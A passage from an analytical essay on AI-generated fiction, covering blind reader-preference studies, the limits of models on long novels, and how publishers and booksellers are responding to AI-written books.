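In blind tests, readers choose the text they prefer without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most careful of these tests. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing and paid them $75 for each piece of up to 450 words, written in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Each writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and details of what should happen in the passage.

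GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. In a second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. They excluded from the training data the original passages that the human writers had imitated.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Both groups judged quality by choosing the better-written excerpt. They judged style by reading a real passage by the author being imitated and choosing the excerpt that was closer to it.

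The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look larger than they are. Each ratio divides the odds of picking the AI excerpt by the odds of picking the human one. Since a reader must pick one or the other, those two odds are inverses, and the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 8.16 therefore means odds of about 2.9 to 1, or the AI excerpt winning 74% of the time. Converted this way, the AI excerpts won this often:

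| Test | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, ordinary model | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, ordinary model | 27% | 57% |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |

Trained writers clearly preferred human work to an ordinary chatbot's, while general readers leaned toward the chatbot's on quality. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its work. Pangram flagged 97% of the ordinary AI excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In a later New York Times quiz, more than 86,000 readers chose the AI passages 54% of the time, a smaller lead.

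The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so their average combines very different tastes. The task also favored the models. The human writers had to imitate someone else instead of using their own voices, and everyone was given the content, so nobody had to invent a plot. Above all, a 450-word excerpt can't show whether a whole story is coherent. The models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better on the same test.

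### Whether a model can sustain a novel

*Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) argues that long fiction is hard for language models for three reasons, despite all the novels in their training data. One is that a good plot has to surprise readers and then seem inevitable in hindsight. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Austen has already planted clues that Wickham is unreliable. A model that writes from beginning to end has to settle each sentence before it has worked out what the ending requires.

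In fiction, later events also change the importance of earlier details. When a dull dinner guest from chapter 2 turns out in chapter 30 to be the murderer, the dinner scene becomes important. Models are unreliable at reinterpreting such scattered details. Elkins's third reason is emotion. Word choice, sentence rhythm and the mood of each scene have to build toward a climax long before it arrives, but AI stories tend to stay pleasant and even.

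Some of Elkins's evidence comes from reading tests, which don't measure writing directly. In one, models judged claims about novels correctly 59.8% of the time when a single sentence held the answer, but only 41.6% when they had to combine evidence from the whole book. Elkins expects the models' limits to be temporary and says results depend heavily on how people use a model. The most successful method her group has found is repeated revision with a person involved.

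Tests of 2026 models support parts of this. *Narrative World Model* (2026) put 176 questions about long fiction to two models. Given the right chapter, Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175. When an ordinary search system had to find the relevant text, each got only 17.6% right. A memory system designed around story structure raised the scores to 89.8% for Claude and 84.1% for Gemini. These models can understand a plot point when given the relevant text, and better tools for finding that text already exist.

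*POLARIS* (2026) tested how well models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write long stories. But the judges were AI models, and GPT-5.4 was both a contestant and a judge. There still seems to be no blind test in which human readers compare complete novels by current models with novels by human authors.

Hart's process includes most of what Elkins says the models lack. A person supplies the outline, and separate rounds of revision fix continuity errors and unfinished character arcs. Elkins's argument therefore explains why a single request produces a poor novel better than it predicts what someone like Hart can sell. Genre readers may also want less surprise than Elkins values. In Chakrabarty's Amazon sample, phrases of five or more words that were absent from the web but appeared in a few earlier books covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy titles, compared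 with 37.7% in the top titles with no AI text and 19.1% in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards. This overlap doesn't prove copying, but it didn't stop the AI-heavy titles from selling well.

Lincoln Michel assumes that *Shy Girl* is largely AI-generated, though Ballard says she wrote it without AI. In Counter Craft, he called the book sloppy but admitted that some people had bought and enjoyed it. He suggested that "LLM slop has achieved human slop levels".

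### Whether major publishers will sell AI novels openly

Publishers have released a few openly AI-assisted books, such as Stephen Marche's 2023 novella *Death of an Author*. These were literary experiments whose method was part of their appeal. None of the Big Five appears to have knowingly sold an ordinary commercial novel that a language model wrote. Simon and Schuster still sells *Daggermouth* but says Wolfe wrote the book.

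The five companies haven't ruled out publishing AI-written books either. In the 2025 open letter, 70 authors, including Margaret Atwood and Jonathan Franzen, asked them to pledge never to release books created by machines. The companies did not make the pledge. Tess Callero, an agent at Europa Content, the agency that dropped Jerry Falade, wondered in The Guardian whether they expected to make money from such books one day. Penguin Random House told the Journal that it saw AI as a tool and "not as a replacement for authors", which describes its current view but doesn't commit it to anything.

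James Daunt, chief executive of the bookstore chain Barnes & Noble, was criticized after saying on the *Today* show in May that if customers wanted AI books, "then we will stock them". He later told the Journal that he had first said the chain didn't sell them at the moment. "We go to great lengths not to sell them," he added, and the company removes books from its online store if it discovers that AI generated them. Barnes & Noble refuses these books now because it believes its customers don't want them, but Daunt left open what it would do if they changed their minds.

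Cindy Spiegel's independent publishing house might publish an exceptional AI work with a clear disclaimer, but she doubts one will appear. She wants books that say something original and doesn't think AI will produce them. Her condition is about quality, so a good enough model could meet it.

Many British novelists expect to lose work to AI. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports a survey of 258 published novelists, 39% of whom said generative AI had already reduced their income, including income from other work that supports their writing. The novelist Tracy Chevalier told The Bookseller that if AI novels were cheaper to make, publishers would "almost inevitably" choose them. She thought readers would buy them as they buy machine-made jumpers instead of hand-knitted ones.

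Her comparison assumes that a publisher would keep the copyright, but US law gives none in text that a chatbot wrote from prompts. She also overlooks that a publisher has little to offer when anyone can make the same product. In the 2025 experiment, 100,000 words of raw text from an ordinary model cost about $3, before any human editing. Gupta and colleagues report that Madeline McIntosh, a former chief executive of Penguin Random House, said in 2025 that publishers' challenge was "not generating more content" but helping readers find books. Hart can already reach readers through Amazon without giving a publisher a share.

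A publisher could also lose authors. The Guardian's report mentions a theory that the big publishers fear alienating a handful of star writers, who almost all oppose AI. An AI novel would have to earn a lot to make up for losing a writer whose every book is a bestseller.

AI-written fiction is more likely to reach publishers through books that are already selling. The Journal reports that publishers don't want to give up a possible source of income if readers turn out to like AI-generated fantasy or science fiction. A house that buys a self-published hit can ask fewer questions, or accept more AI assistance than it would have a year earlier, without announcing a change in policy. One agent told the Journal, "thank God, we're still canceling these books," but didn't know whether that would last.

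A novel labeled as AI-generated would be a riskier release, because the Amazon sales records cover only unlabeled books. A publisher could measure how disclosure affects sales by selling the same AI-generated novel in two comparable markets, with a clear notice on the cover in only one. The publisher would have to tell buyers in the other market afterwards, and some would probably want refunds.
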